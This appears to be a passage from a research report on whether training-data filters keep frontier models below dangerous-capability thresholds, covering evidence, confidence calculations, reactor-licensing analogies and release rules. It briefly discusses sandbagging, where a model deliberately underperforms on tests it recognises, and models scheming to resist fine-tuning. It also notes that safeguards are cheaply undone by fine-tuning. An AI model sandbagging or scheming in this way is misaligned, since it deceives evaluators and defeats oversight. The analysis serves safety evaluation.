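Capability tests can confirm that a filtered model is below the threshold, but they can't show that the filter is the reason. A model that scores 30% when the threshold is 50% might have scored 32% without the filter. The inability claim is true either way, so the developer should not have to prove anything about the filter to release that particular model under the conditions that evaluators tested.

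The reason for a low test score does matter when the argument goes beyond what the evaluators tested. A developer might claim, for example, that no future prompting technique will extract hazardous knowledge because the model never acquired it. That claim depends on the filter having worked, which a low score can't establish. The reason also matters when a developer cites the filter as grounds for dropping another safeguard or for expecting the next, larger model to be safe. If the first model was safe only because it was generally weak, the larger one may not be safe.

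Showing that the filter caused a low score is hard, even for a single fact. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that removing documents relevant to particular facts from training data consistently made models less likely to learn those facts, but did not always prevent it. Maiwald and colleagues similarly point out that although an earlier study improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it, nobody knows how well the model would have done if its developers had not filtered the data.

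Showing that the filter caused a low score requires a comparison. Paired runs provide the cleanest one, followed by randomised filtering inside the frontier run and the restored copy. The leakage audit gives indirect evidence, since a filter that let most of the hazardous text through is unlikely to have caused the low score.

### Why full-size tests don't make small runs redundant

If evaluators could test the finished model perfectly, the safety case could ignore the small runs. Those runs would still help the developer design the filter.

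Real tests can still miss abilities, however, because evaluators stop too early or because a model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging very unlikely for the models of 2024. It is harder to dismiss now because recent models show more signs of knowing when they are being evaluated, as OpenAI reported of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. A model may recognise a test without sandbagging, but it has to recognise tests in order to sandbag only on them.

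Evidence about training data doesn't depend on how the model behaves during a test. A model can't conceal a fact that it never learned and can't work out. If a developer can show that its filter caught nearly all the hazardous text, and that such filters cause real ignorance in models of several sizes, a low test score from the finished model becomes much more believable. How much more believable it becomes depends on how often the tests would miss a real ability, which the risk estimate has to address.

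The two kinds of evidence aren't completely independent. The same experts may decide which documents count as hazardous and which questions go into the test, so both the filter and the test could miss a skill the experts overlook. Fine-tuning on the removed material wouldn't reveal that mistake either, because that material wouldn't include the relevant text. Evaluators could reduce this risk by asking a separate group of experts to write practical tasks without seeing the filter's definition of the subject.

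Evaluators can also use small runs to question results that look too good. Suppose they forecast from these runs that the filtered frontier model will score between 35% and 45%. A score of 60% would suggest that the filter leaked or that the model reconstructed what was missing. A score of 26% would also contradict the forecast, and the evaluators should check for a broken tool, weak elicitation or sandbagging before they accept it as evidence that the filter worked better than expected.

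## Carrying doubt about scale into a risk estimate

Some doubt always remains after the small proxy runs and the tests of the finished model, and someone has to decide whether that doubt is small enough to accept. Safety engineers disagree about whether to put numbers on it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to do so for frontier AI. It applies Assurance 2.0, a general method for safety cases, to the cyber inability template of Goemans and colleagues.

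### How Assurance 2.0 assesses confidence

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) introduced the method, which deals with logic, objections and numbers, in that order. The goal is an argument that has withstood so many challenges that no credible new information would change the decision.

Logical soundness requires each deductive step to be valid and each piece of evidence to be strong enough to pass a threshold. To make the steps valid, the developer usually has to write down assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. Barrett and colleagues use the example of a developer claiming it could take a model offline within seven days of a new kind of cyberattack, because it would detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five and shut the model down within one. The total is seven days only if no time is lost between the steps, so the argument must include that assumption as a side-claim.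 In an argument from small proxy runs, the corresponding side-claim is that the filter's effect follows the same trend at untested model sizes.

To weigh evidence, it is not enough to ask how probable the claim is once the evidence is in, because the claim may have been probable all along. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recommend looking at measures such as

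log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

where C is the claim and E the evidence. If the evidence would probably have turned up whether or not the claim was true, the ratio is close to 1, its logarithm is close to zero, and the evidence has almost no weight. A second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising unless the claim were true, even to someone who already knew about the first. Assurance 2.0 does not say how much weight is enough, which leaves the developer to propose a threshold and defend it.

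Someone also has to supply the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried a panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini with different job descriptions. The panel revised its estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, it was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. The researchers then used it to estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters from the cyber template was correct. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. The eighth, for the claim that models scheme to get around fine-tuning, was 19%. Repeating the procedure ten times changed the estimates by only a few percentage points. The estimates are therefore reproducible, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because 50 copies of one model probably share most of its mistakes.

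Defeaters come in three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a filtered frontier model that passes a test of dangerous ability. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as the largest models in a scaling study having been trained only once. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound. "The trend could reverse above 5 billion parameters" is an undercutting defeater. It is particularly awkward because no number of ordinary runs below that size can rule it out.

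Under Assurance 2.0, a claim with an open defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top one, until the developer refutes the defeater or accepts it as a minor residual doubt. A high probability elsewhere in the argument can't make up for this. Under these rules, a safety case that rested on small proxy runs alone would fail before anyone estimated the risk.

Barrett and colleagues want people outside the developer to look for defeaters too, since a team building a safety case has a motive to find the system safe. They cite an external review of a missile defence system, which found that the system could launch by accident. One person involved thought the reviewers noticed this partly because they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

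Any doubts that remain after this are residual. The developer must judge their likelihood and severity and explicitly accept the risk. Barrett and colleagues admit that this is hard for dangers nobody has yet imagined. They also propose adding a category for doubts about the world outside the developer's control. For a filtered model, that would include the chance that someone publishes a well-organised collection of the removed material after the model is released.

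### How doubts add up

Suppose an argument needs all five of the premises set out at the beginning, and each has a 5% chance of being false. The argument fails if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that can't be larger than the sum of the separate probabilities:

doubt in the conclusion ≤ 5% + 5% + 5% + 5% + 5% = 25%

The limit holds even if the premises tend to fail together. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. If they always fail together, the chance is 5%, but that assumption needs a reason. To keep the doubt in the conclusion to 5%, each premise would need about 99% confidence.

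Barrett and colleagues ran the same calculation on the seven-day shutdown claim, which has seven components, counting side-claims. Each component needed 99.3% confidence for the claim to reach 95%. When they gave the components illustrative values between 60% and 90%, multiplying them left 17% confidence in the claim, and adding up the doubts left 0%. The claim is only a small fragment of a full safety case.

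The premises of a filter argument are unlikely to carry equal doubt. If the first premise (the small runs measured a real effect) carries 2% doubt and the second (the effect persists at frontier size) carries 20%, repeating the small runs until the first premise was certain would lower the total doubt by only two percentage points. Small runs are cheap and easy to do, which makes it tempting to spend effort on the premise where it reduces doubt least.

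A well-known flaw of adding up doubts is that a more thorough argument gets a worse score because it has more components. Bloomfield and Rushby, who had earlier proposed the method, no longer recommend it for general use. They keep it for some kinds of step and discuss the shutdown sequence as an example. The five premises form a similar chain, in which the argument fails if any one of them is false. Adding their doubts therefore gives a fair upper limit on the doubt about the whole argument.

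When two pieces of evidence independently support the *same* claim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts, so confidence rises as evidence accumulates. If testing leaves 5% doubt about a piece of software and a separate analysis of its code leaves 10%, the two together leave 0.5%.

Many practitioners distrust all such calculations. According to Barrett and colleagues, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom had negative views of quantitative methods and one of whom had a positive view. The study also describes an alternative that avoids probabilities. If an argument has eight known defeaters and the developer has resolved six, its score is written 6|8. This score shows how many known defeaters the developer has resolved, but it counts a trivial defeater the same as a fatal one.

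Part of the distrust comes from confusing the probability stated in a claim with confidence in the claim itself. A weather forecaster can say there is a 10% chance of rain, and a listener can separately ask how reliable the forecaster is. A safety case can claim that a model is under the threshold, with some confidence in that claim, or it can claim that the model has at most a 5% chance of being over it. Bloomfield and Rushby advise anyone who wants a probability to put it inside the claim, where reviewers can see and challenge the reasoning behind it.

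### A worked example

The following example does that for doubt about scale. All its numbers are illustrative. They aren't estimates for any real filter or model.

At frontier size, the filter's effect could keep growing, level off or reverse. Before looking at any evidence, a reviewer gives each outcome a prior probability and judges how likely the finished model would be to exceed the capability threshold in each case. The last two columns give the chance of an encouraging trend in small runs, first for ordinary runs and then for runs designed to expose a coming reversal.

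| Filter's effect at frontier size | Prior probability | Chance of exceeding the threshold | Contribution to risk | Chance of an encouraging trend, ordinary runs | Chance of an encouraging trend, designed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Levels off | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reverses | 0.2 | 0.7 | 14.0% | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The contributions add up to 20.5%, which is the risk before any evidence.

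Now the ordinary small runs come back with an encouraging trend. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer multiplies each prior by the chance of seeing that trend, which gives 0.45, 0.24 and 0.14, and divides by their total of 0.83. The new probabilities are 0.54, 0.29 and 0.17, and the risk becomes

0.54 × 0.01 + 0.29 × 0.2 + 0.17 × 0.7 ≈ 18%

The growing effect seen in small models barely changes the risk estimate, because they would probably show it even if the effect later reversed at sizes they don't reach. Another batch of the same runs would help even less, since it would mostly repeat the first batch's findings.

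Next, evaluators test the finished model. Their test catches 90% of models that exceed the threshold and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. If the model passes, the risk is

(0.18 × 0.1) / (0.18 × 0.1 + 0.82 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

Without the small runs, the same test would have lowered the risk from 20.5% to 2.6%, so nearly all of the reduction comes from the test.

The small runs would be much more useful if researchers designed them to detect a coming reversal, for example by varying the leakage rate at several model sizes. If an encouraging trend then had only a 10% chance of appearing when the effect was going to reverse, the three products would become 0.45, 0.24 and 0.02, and the risk would fall to about 9% before anyone had trained the large model. Passing a full-size test as well would reduce it to 1.1%.

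The weight-of-evidence ratio is how likely a result is for a model below the threshold, divided by how likely it is for one above it. The ratio is 1.16 for an encouraging trend from ordinary runs, about 2.5 for one from the designed runs, and 9.5 for a passed full-size test.

The designed runs could also show warning signs, in which case the risk estimate would rise to about 48% and the developer could change the filter or plan other safeguards before paying for the large run. An experiment that could reveal such signs is more useful than one that was always likely to be reassuring.

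But researchers have to justify the 10% figure, because small runs can't expose a reversal that depends on long reasoning or on a sudden jump in learning from leaked text. If mechanisms like these account for half the probability of a reversal, small runs have about a 40% chance of showing an encouraging trend even when a reversal will follow at larger scale, and that trend lowers the risk only to 14%.

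After the designed runs, 72% of the remaining risk comes from the case in which the effect levels off and the frontier model is too capable anyway. Better evidence about reversal can't remove that risk.

The starting probabilities are the easiest part of the example to dispute, so the next table repeats the calculation for an optimist, who assigns the three cases probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and a pessimist, who assigns them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

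| Evidence | Optimist | Original example | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 20.5% | 41.2% |
| Ordinary small runs | 6.4% | 18.1% | 38.3% |
| Designed small runs | 4.1% | 9.4% | 18.0% |
| Ordinary small runs and a passed full-size test | 0.7% | 2.3% | 6.1% |
| Designed small runs and a passed full-size test | 0.4% | 1.1% | 2.3% |

An encouraging trend from ordinary runs barely changes the gap between the optimist and the pessimist. After seeing it, the optimist is more than 93% confident that the model is below the threshold, but was nearly as confident before. A safety case should report both the starting and final figures, because the final figure alone doesn't show how little the trend added.

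A passed full-size test lowers everyone's estimate by a large factor, but the pessimist's is still more than eight times the optimist's. If the acceptable risk were 5%, they would disagree about the release after seeing the same evidence. The designed runs would settle that disagreement by bringing the pessimist's figure down to 2.3%.

### Tests that share a blind spot

The example assumes that the full-size test is equally good at catching a capable model whatever made it capable, which could easily be wrong. Suppose the filter's effect reverses because the model can reconstruct the missing knowledge by reasoning for hours, but the evaluators give it only a few minutes per question. Their test might catch 90% of capable models in the first two cases but only 50% when the effect has reversed. After ordinary small runs and a passed test, the risk would then be 7.8% instead of 2.3%.

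With the designed runs, the final figure would be 2.0%, almost six percentage points lower than without them. The designed runs lower the figure by only about one point when the full-size test isn't weak at detecting reversal. Small runs that address reversal are therefore worth much more when the full-size test has that weakness.

Running more tests works well if the tests fail for different reasons. In the original example, a second independent test of the same quality would lower the risk from 2.3% to about 0.2%. If the second test gave the same result as the first on every model, it would add nothing. Two benchmarks that the same experts wrote from the same papers could be almost that redundant.

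Bloomfield and Rushby deal with uncertain overlap between pieces of evidence by calculating both extremes. If two pieces each give 49% confidence in a claim, together they give 49% if they overlap completely, 74% if they are independent and 98% if they cover entirely separate concerns. Where nobody can show independence, the cautious choice is to credit only the stronger piece.

Partial overlap also limits how far testing can lower the risk estimate. Suppose one capable model in twenty has a dangerous skill that the experts never thought to test, and so would pass every test they could write. If the estimate starts at 18%, no number of tests from those experts could bring it below about 1.1%, even if the tests never gave a false alarm. Lowering it further would require a different kind of evidence, such as tasks from a separate group of experts or an audit of the training data.

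The 90% detection rate needs its own evidence. The positive control, a copy fine-tuned on the removed material, only partly checks this rate, because flagging one copy does not show that the test would catch nine in ten capable models.

### How reactor licensing handles scale

Nuclear engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They need to know whether emergency cooling would protect a reactor's fuel if a large pipe broke, but they can't break a pipe in a working plant to find out. So they build smaller test rigs, check a computer model against the measurements, and use that model to predict what would happen in the plant.

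US rules limit the temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel to about 1,204 °C. Until 1988, applicants had to use a list of deliberately pessimistic assumptions, known as Appendix K, to show that they met this limit. For instance, they had to assume that the fuel would give off 1.2 times as much heat after shutdown as an industry standard predicted. A revised rule also let them use a realistic calculation, provided that they quantified its uncertainty and showed what the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called "a high probability that the criteria will not be exceeded".

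The NRC and its contractors developed a method for doing this, called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU), where "code" means the computer model. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) describes its 14 steps. Engineers choose an accident and a type of plant, then rank the physical processes by importance. They freeze the model so that nobody can alter it after the checks. They compare its predictions with experiments, and devote one step to how its errors change with the size of the test rig. In the last steps, they combine all the uncertainties into a single statement about the plant.

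That step on scale proved useful in the first demonstration. After a pipe breaks, steam can sweep emergency cooling water out of the reactor before it reaches the bottom of the vessel. The engineers compared the computer model's predictions with results from rigs at one-fifteenth, two-fifteenths and one-fifth scale, and from a full-scale rig of that part of the reactor. The model overestimated how much water would get through at small scale and underestimated it at full scale, so a correction based only on the smaller rigs would have made the full-scale prediction worse.

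This error had made the predicted peak temperature too high, and correcting it lowered the prediction by 19 °C. Correcting another error, a heat-transfer formula that represented scale poorly, added 89 °C at the most dangerous point of the accident. With all the corrections, the engineers were 95% confident that the cladding would stay below 856 °C, well under the limit.

Boyack and colleagues treated results from small rigs that imitated the whole reactor as only "supportive". The results gave them confidence that the computer model included the right processes, but they would not apply the size of the model's errors on the rigs directly to a full-size plant.

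The NRC has since added the same approach to its routine guidance. Its *Regulatory Guide* notice (2006) announced Regulatory Guide 1.203, which advises companies on how to develop and assess such models. The matching instructions for reviewers, the NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), require a scaling analysis that identifies where a rig behaves differently from the plant. Applicants must account for those differences in the uncertainty estimate, and the total uncertainty must be smaller than the safety margin. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, includes CSAU in its advice to inspectors who assess safety cases.

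Several of these habits would suit hazard filters. A developer could freeze its filter and training recipe before the small runs, so that the results describe the procedure it will actually use. Reviewers could also look for errors that cancel out. The NRC warns of a case in which a computer model predicted the cladding temperature well but got the amount of steam in the core wrong. Similarly, a forecast of a filtered model's average loss could be accurate but misleading if the model was worse than expected at predicting specialist terms and better than expected at everything else.

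The reactor method relies on known similarity laws, which filters lack. Fluid engineers can often combine speed, size, density and viscosity into a single number without units, the Reynolds number. If that number is the same in a small pipe and a large one of the same shape, the flow has the same pattern in both. No single rig can match a reactor in every respect, but engineers know from theory which numbers matter and how far a given rig is from the right values. OECD/NEA (2016) covers eight methods for scaling whole systems, and ASME, an engineering society, publishes a standard on scaling analysis. In one study for the NRC, engineers used such an analysis to check whether three existing rigs, in Oregon, Japan and Italy, represented a new Westinghouse reactor.

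Nobody knows the equivalent numbers for a hazard filter. Plausible candidates include the number of training tokens per parameter and the number of times each leaked fact appears during training. A researcher could hold both constant between a small run and a frontier run, but no theory implies that the filter would then have the same effect in both. Without such a theory, researchers can't tell how much a small run distorts the result.

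The NRC also distinguishes between two kinds of equation in a reactor model. Some express basic physical laws, such as conservation of energy, and hold at any size. Others are formulas fitted to experiments, and reviewers must confirm that these are valid over the full range of conditions in the accident. The scaling laws for language models are all of the second kind. Under the NRC's rule, reviewers would reject a power law fitted to models of up to 5 billion parameters and then used for a model trained with 170,000 times as much compute.

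Reactor engineers could also test one part of a plant at full scale, though not the whole plant, and that was how they discovered the change in direction. Developers could partly copy this through the proposed test of filtering a random selection of harmless subjects inside the frontier run.

### Probabilities, fixed margins and worst cases

The two approaches to uncertainty in Appendix K and CSAU also apply to filters. A regulator can require a probability, as in CSAU, or a fixed margin large enough to make the probability unimportant, as in Appendix K.

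Probabilities make people state what they believe. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, when officials disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. Probabilities also help identify which experiment would be most useful next, as with the designed runs in the worked example, and they can reveal that a margin is much larger than it needs to be. When engineers removed five of Appendix K's pessimistic assumptions one at a time, the predicted peak temperature in the later part of the accident fell by about 390 °C. That hidden margin had restricted how plant owners ran their reactors.

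People can also trust a number too much when they forget where it came from. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were seriously worried about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on risk estimates that were far too low. A 2.3% risk for a filtered model would look precise in a report to a board of directors, even if every figure behind it were a guess.

The 2.3% chance of exceeding the capability threshold is also far from the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which is a one in ten million chance per year of a mass-casualty event. A model with that 2.3% chance would meet the limit only if exceeding the threshold led to such an event with a probability below about four in a million per year. Nobody can estimate either probability well enough to show that the model meets the limit.

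Fixed margins avoid this kind of calculation. For example, a regulator could require a filter's compute slowdown to be ten times the break-even value, or set the pass mark of a test well below the dangerous level. Anyone can check whether the developer has met the rule, and the developer can't satisfy it by choosing convenient priors. But somebody has to choose the factor of ten. A margin of that size could be enough if the slope of a trend is wrong by a factor of a few, but it might be useless if the trend reverses. It also covers errors only in the quantity it applies to. The NRC tells reviewers that caution in one part of a calculation does not make the whole calculation cautious, since another part may err in the opposite direction.

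Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a fixed margin to allow for further training after release that uses over 10% of the compute used for pretraining. In the experiments on protein models and small language models, researchers needed well under 1% of pretraining compute to restore what a filter had removed. A safety case with this margin would therefore have to assume that anyone who can fine-tune the model and obtain suitable data can undo the filter.

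The most cautious approach is to assume the worst about anything the evidence doesn't settle. For a filter, that means assuming the filtered model is as dangerous as an unfiltered one would have been. The developer then gives the filter no credit and has to rely on tests of the finished model or on other safeguards. This approach is simple and hard to argue with, but it ignores real evidence that filters work and gives developers less reason to build good ones.

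A reasonable compromise would be to follow CSAU, in which Boyack and colleagues used probability distributions for seven quantities they could measure, such as how well the fuel conducts heat. For effects they couldn't model properly, they calculated a limit and added it separately. A filter's safety case could similarly use probabilities for the leakage rate and the noise between runs, since developers can measure both. It could then make a worst-case assumption about reversal at frontier size, which developers can't measure.

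In the worked example, a reviewer who assumes that the effect has reversed starts with a risk of 70%. One passed test lowers this to about 20%, and a second, independent one lowers it to 2.5%. The reviewer who averaged over all three cases reached 2.3% after a single passed test, so in this example a reviewer who assumes the worst about scale needs one more independent passed test to reach a similar estimate.

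## What the evidence can justify in release decisions and regulation

A 2% chance that a filtered model is more dangerous than it looks may be acceptable if the developer can quickly switch the model off, but unacceptable if anyone can download it. The fifth premise, that being below the capability threshold makes a release acceptable, therefore has to hold for each decision separately. A developer with a hazard filter faces four main decisions: which filter to use, whether to start the frontier run, whether to offer the finished model through a monitored interface, and whether to publish its parameters (weights).

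### Before there is a model to test

Small proxy runs can reasonably be the main evidence for choosing a filter. The developer can easily change the filter until the frontier training run starts, and every later test and safeguard remains in place even if the choice is poor.

Once training begins, filtering too little is a worse mistake than filtering too much. A developer that removed too much text can add it back with further training, but removing knowledge after pretraining is much harder, as the tests of unlearning and circuit breaking showed. If small runs show no clear difference between two filters, the developer should usually choose the stricter one, unless it can't temporarily do without the biology that the stricter filter removes.

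Starting the training run can commit the developer to spending hundreds of millions of dollars that it won't recover if the filter fails. But the developer can still stop the run, and the public doesn't have access to the model yet. The main danger at this stage is theft, because the developer can no more control a stolen copy than a published one. A good result in small models therefore doesn't justify guarding the parameters less carefully than those of an unfiltered model, at least until evaluators have tested the finished model.

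Small-model results can help a developer decide whether to start a large training run, provided that its plan still works if those results turn out to be wrong about the large model. The developer therefore needs to have classifiers, monitoring and stronger security ready before the large run ends. A company that has budgeted only for the filter working will be under heavy pressure to conclude that it works, because by the time it can test the large model properly, it will have spent the money and may have announced a launch date.

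### A model the developer can withdraw

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A company could likewise withdraw a filtered model that turned out to have too much hazardous knowledge, but it couldn't take back answers users had already received.

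A hosted model also has other safeguards behind the filter, such as classifiers, monitoring and user vetting. These tend to fail for different reasons than the filter does. A new jailbreak can get past a classifier without adding to what the model knows, and hazardous text that slips into the training data can weaken the filter's protection without affecting the classifier. Having both is therefore worthwhile, even if neither is very reliable. Small-model evidence can fairly support the claim that the filter adds some protection, and if that claim is wrong, the developer loses one of several layers.

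Small proxy runs of a filter can't justify relaxing the other safeguards, though developers may want to. Anthropic acknowledges that refusal training and classifiers are hard to make robust without also making the model worse at harmless requests, which hinders biologists. If the model knew nothing dangerous, the company could let more of their questions through, which is a good reason to build a filter. But classifiers also guard against what the model can look up, so relaxing them requires tests of the finished model with a browser and documents.

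### A model that nobody can recall

OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b the way it withdrew the GPT-4o update. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and nobody can reliably stop them from using or sharing the copies they have. Users can also switch off any classifier outside the model. People have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards.

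A filter is one of the few protections that remain after publication, so it is worth more for an open model than for a hosted one. Unfortunately, mistakes about the filter also cost more. Suppose a model has a probability p of being above the threshold and, if it is, people keep trying to misuse it at a steady rate. It stays in use for t months, and the other safeguards let through a fraction u of the attempts. Then

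expected harm ∝ p × t × u

Suppose a company would discover the problem in a hosted model and withdraw the model after two months, and its classifiers would let through a tenth of the attempts. Then t × u is 0.2. For an open model that people use for three years with no safeguard besides the filter, it is 36, or 180 times as large. A developer willing to accept a 5% chance of error for the hosted model would need a chance below 0.03% for the open one to keep the expected harm the same. In the previous section's worked example, even two independent tests of the finished model only reduced the risk to about 0.2%.

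These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the benefits of open models and the possibility that attackers could use an unfiltered model instead. Still, it is hard to find plausible numbers for which the two decisions would need similar evidence. A filter can easily be the best safeguard for an open model and still not be good enough to justify releasing that model.

For an open model, the most informative test is to fine-tune a copy on the removed material. If the copy stays below the threshold, the developer has a good argument for releasing the model, and the exact effect of the filter hardly matters. If the copy exceeds the threshold, the argument for release depends on attackers being unable to collect the material, because they can easily afford the computing. Small proxy runs provide no evidence about how easily attackers could collect it.

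Developers already publish filtered biological models, including Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3-open. Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering as the usual safeguard for such models, but note that researchers had not established how well the filters resist tampering. They found that restoring a filtered protein model took less than $80 of computing, but this result came after both Evo 2 and ESM3-open were available to download.

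A developer can delay the irreversible step of publishing a model's parameters by releasing the model in stages. It could first run the model on its own servers, then let outsiders fine-tune it through an interface that records what they do, and publish the parameters only if nothing alarming happens. This is probably the most practical way to reduce the risk, though a patient attacker can wait for the last stage.

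More technical forms of partial release are not ready. A developer could keep some layers of the network on its own servers, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of a model, and constant communication with the servers slows the model down. A developer could also publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters.

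### Filters, classifiers, modules and data controls

Researchers disagree about which safeguards deserve the most effort, partly because they have different kinds of release in mind.

O'Brien and colleagues see filtering as a promising layer of protection for open models because it changes what a model knows, whereas most safeguards only change how it responds. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* quotes co-author Stephen Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That overstates the result, since the filtered models did improve when the team fine-tuned them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, with Casper as first author, is more careful. It accepts that enough fine-tuning on enough data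 can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this sufficiently difficult.

The same paper suggests why a filter might still be useful when a model can search the web. Human experts are better than other people at finding answers in their own field, so a model that knows nothing about virology may also be worse at finding virology answers online. Nobody seems to have tested this directly in large models. If true, it would considerably strengthen the case for filtering, because searching is otherwise the easiest way around a filter.

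Wei thinks an effective filter for biology would probably remove too much legitimate science, and prefers classifiers. But classifiers work only for models that a company runs on its own computers.

Roland and colleagues would rather control who gets access to each ability. For each risky subject, their GRAM method adds a small module to every layer of the network. Training on virology papers always updates the virology module, but updates the shared parameters on only some of the batches (about half in the main experiment). A developer could leave the module in place for a vetted laboratory, switch it off for everyone else and delete it before publishing the parameters.

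By Anthropic's count, a single GRAM run with four risky subjects produces 16 configurations. Training even five separate filtered models would take five times the compute of one run.

Modules could also help with the problem of evidence, because a developer could test a finished frontier model with its virology module on and then off, which would come close to a paired run at full size. But researchers have only shown that GRAM imitates filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and adding modules would complicate a production run. Until the developer deletes the modules, the parameters also contain the hazardous knowledge, so theft would do more damage than with a filtered model. Neither filtering nor modules can cleanly separate subjects that overlap too much.

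Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering "does not by itself constitute a robust safeguard" and that society may also need to control access to the models or their training data. They found that in 650-million-parameter models, removing some viral families from the training data mostly reduced performance on those families and had little effect on others. A model seems to need data on a family to predict its proteins well, so restricting data on the most dangerous viruses could limit future models without much harm to other research.

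Data controls are limited because most of the relevant protein data is already public. They would work better for data from new experiments. They would probably also have to cover close relatives of the dangerous viruses, since fine-tuning Evo 2 on related viruses was enough for it to predict a species that researchers had left out.

For a hosted model, the evidence favours relying mainly on classifiers, with a filter as an extra layer. For an open model, the choice is between filtering the pretraining data and deleting modules, and either would be harder to undo if the hazardous data were difficult to get.

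### What the European Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include helping people carry out biological attacks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can show that they comply. The European Commission notes that the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law.

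Small proxy runs fit best under the Code's category of "model-independent information", since it has no provision specifically about evidence from smaller models. The category covers research that can help assess several models and isn't about a particular one. Signatories must gather such information and use it to design their tests, but they must also evaluate the model itself, so a developer can't normally replace full-size tests with small runs. Under a passage on precaution, developers are asked to extrapolate research trends when identifying risks, but the passage doesn't cover extrapolating to rule a risk out.

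Signatories may develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. The margin must account for uncertainty about the model's abilities, the tests and the safeguards. Samwald and colleagues give the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example. Filters have no such record, because nobody has published a forecast of a filter's effect at frontier size and then checked it. A developer that relies on a filter should therefore leave a wide margin.

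The Code's first example of a safeguard is filtering training data, although the example concerns bad behaviour, not hazardous knowledge. The Code requires every safeguard to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. A filter could meet this requirement for a hosted model that users can't fine-tune and fail it for an open version of the same model. The Code also requires more thorough testing of a safeguard the more a release decision depends on it. A developer that treats its filter as a minor extra can therefore do fairly modest tests, but one that bases an inability claim on the filter needs very good evidence.

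Evaluators are required to try at least as hard as the relevant attackers would to draw out the model's abilities, and to give it the tools that users are likely to have. They must have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. For most tasks, 20 working days counts as enough time. In most cases, the developer must also bring in qualified outside evaluators.

These rules fit filters imperfectly. The version with the fewest safeguards usually means one without refusal training or classifiers, which is still a filtered model. To see the filter's effect, evaluators need a copy fine-tuned on the removed material, and the Code doesn't specifically mention such a copy. A developer could reasonably produce one anyway, because it has to test its safeguards against fine-tuning attacks.

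The Code allows one kind of comparison between models. A developer can skip some requirements if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has been through the process or was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, create no materially different scenarios for harm, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk.

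A filtered frontier model might well match an older model's score on a virology exam, but it would usually fail the last condition because it would be much better at reasoning and using tools. The comparison also needs a wide enough margin for measurement error.

Signatories must report the conditions under which their argument would no longer hold. For a filtered model, the obvious ones are someone publishing a good collection of the removed material or finding an easier way to restore the knowledge. If either happens, the developer must update its report. If the risk has become unacceptable, it must also take measures that may include withdrawing or recalling the model, though it can't recall a model whose parameters have been published.

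### American laws, company policies and outside auditors

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes a similar approach. Both laws mostly let developers choose what evidence to use, and neither sets a standard for results from smaller models.

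The California law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could matter for claims about filters. If a developer announced that its frontier model could not help with biological weapons, and its only evidence came from models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the compute, it would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable.

Company policies focus on the abilities of the model itself. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by the research organisation METR, found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, for example for help with biological weapons. The companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, commit to testing whether their models are approaching a threshold and to strengthening security and other safeguards if they are.

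Under such a policy, a company avoids the cost of stronger safeguards if its filter keeps the model below the threshold. The company therefore has a financial reason to believe that the filter works, which makes it more important for someone outside the company to check.

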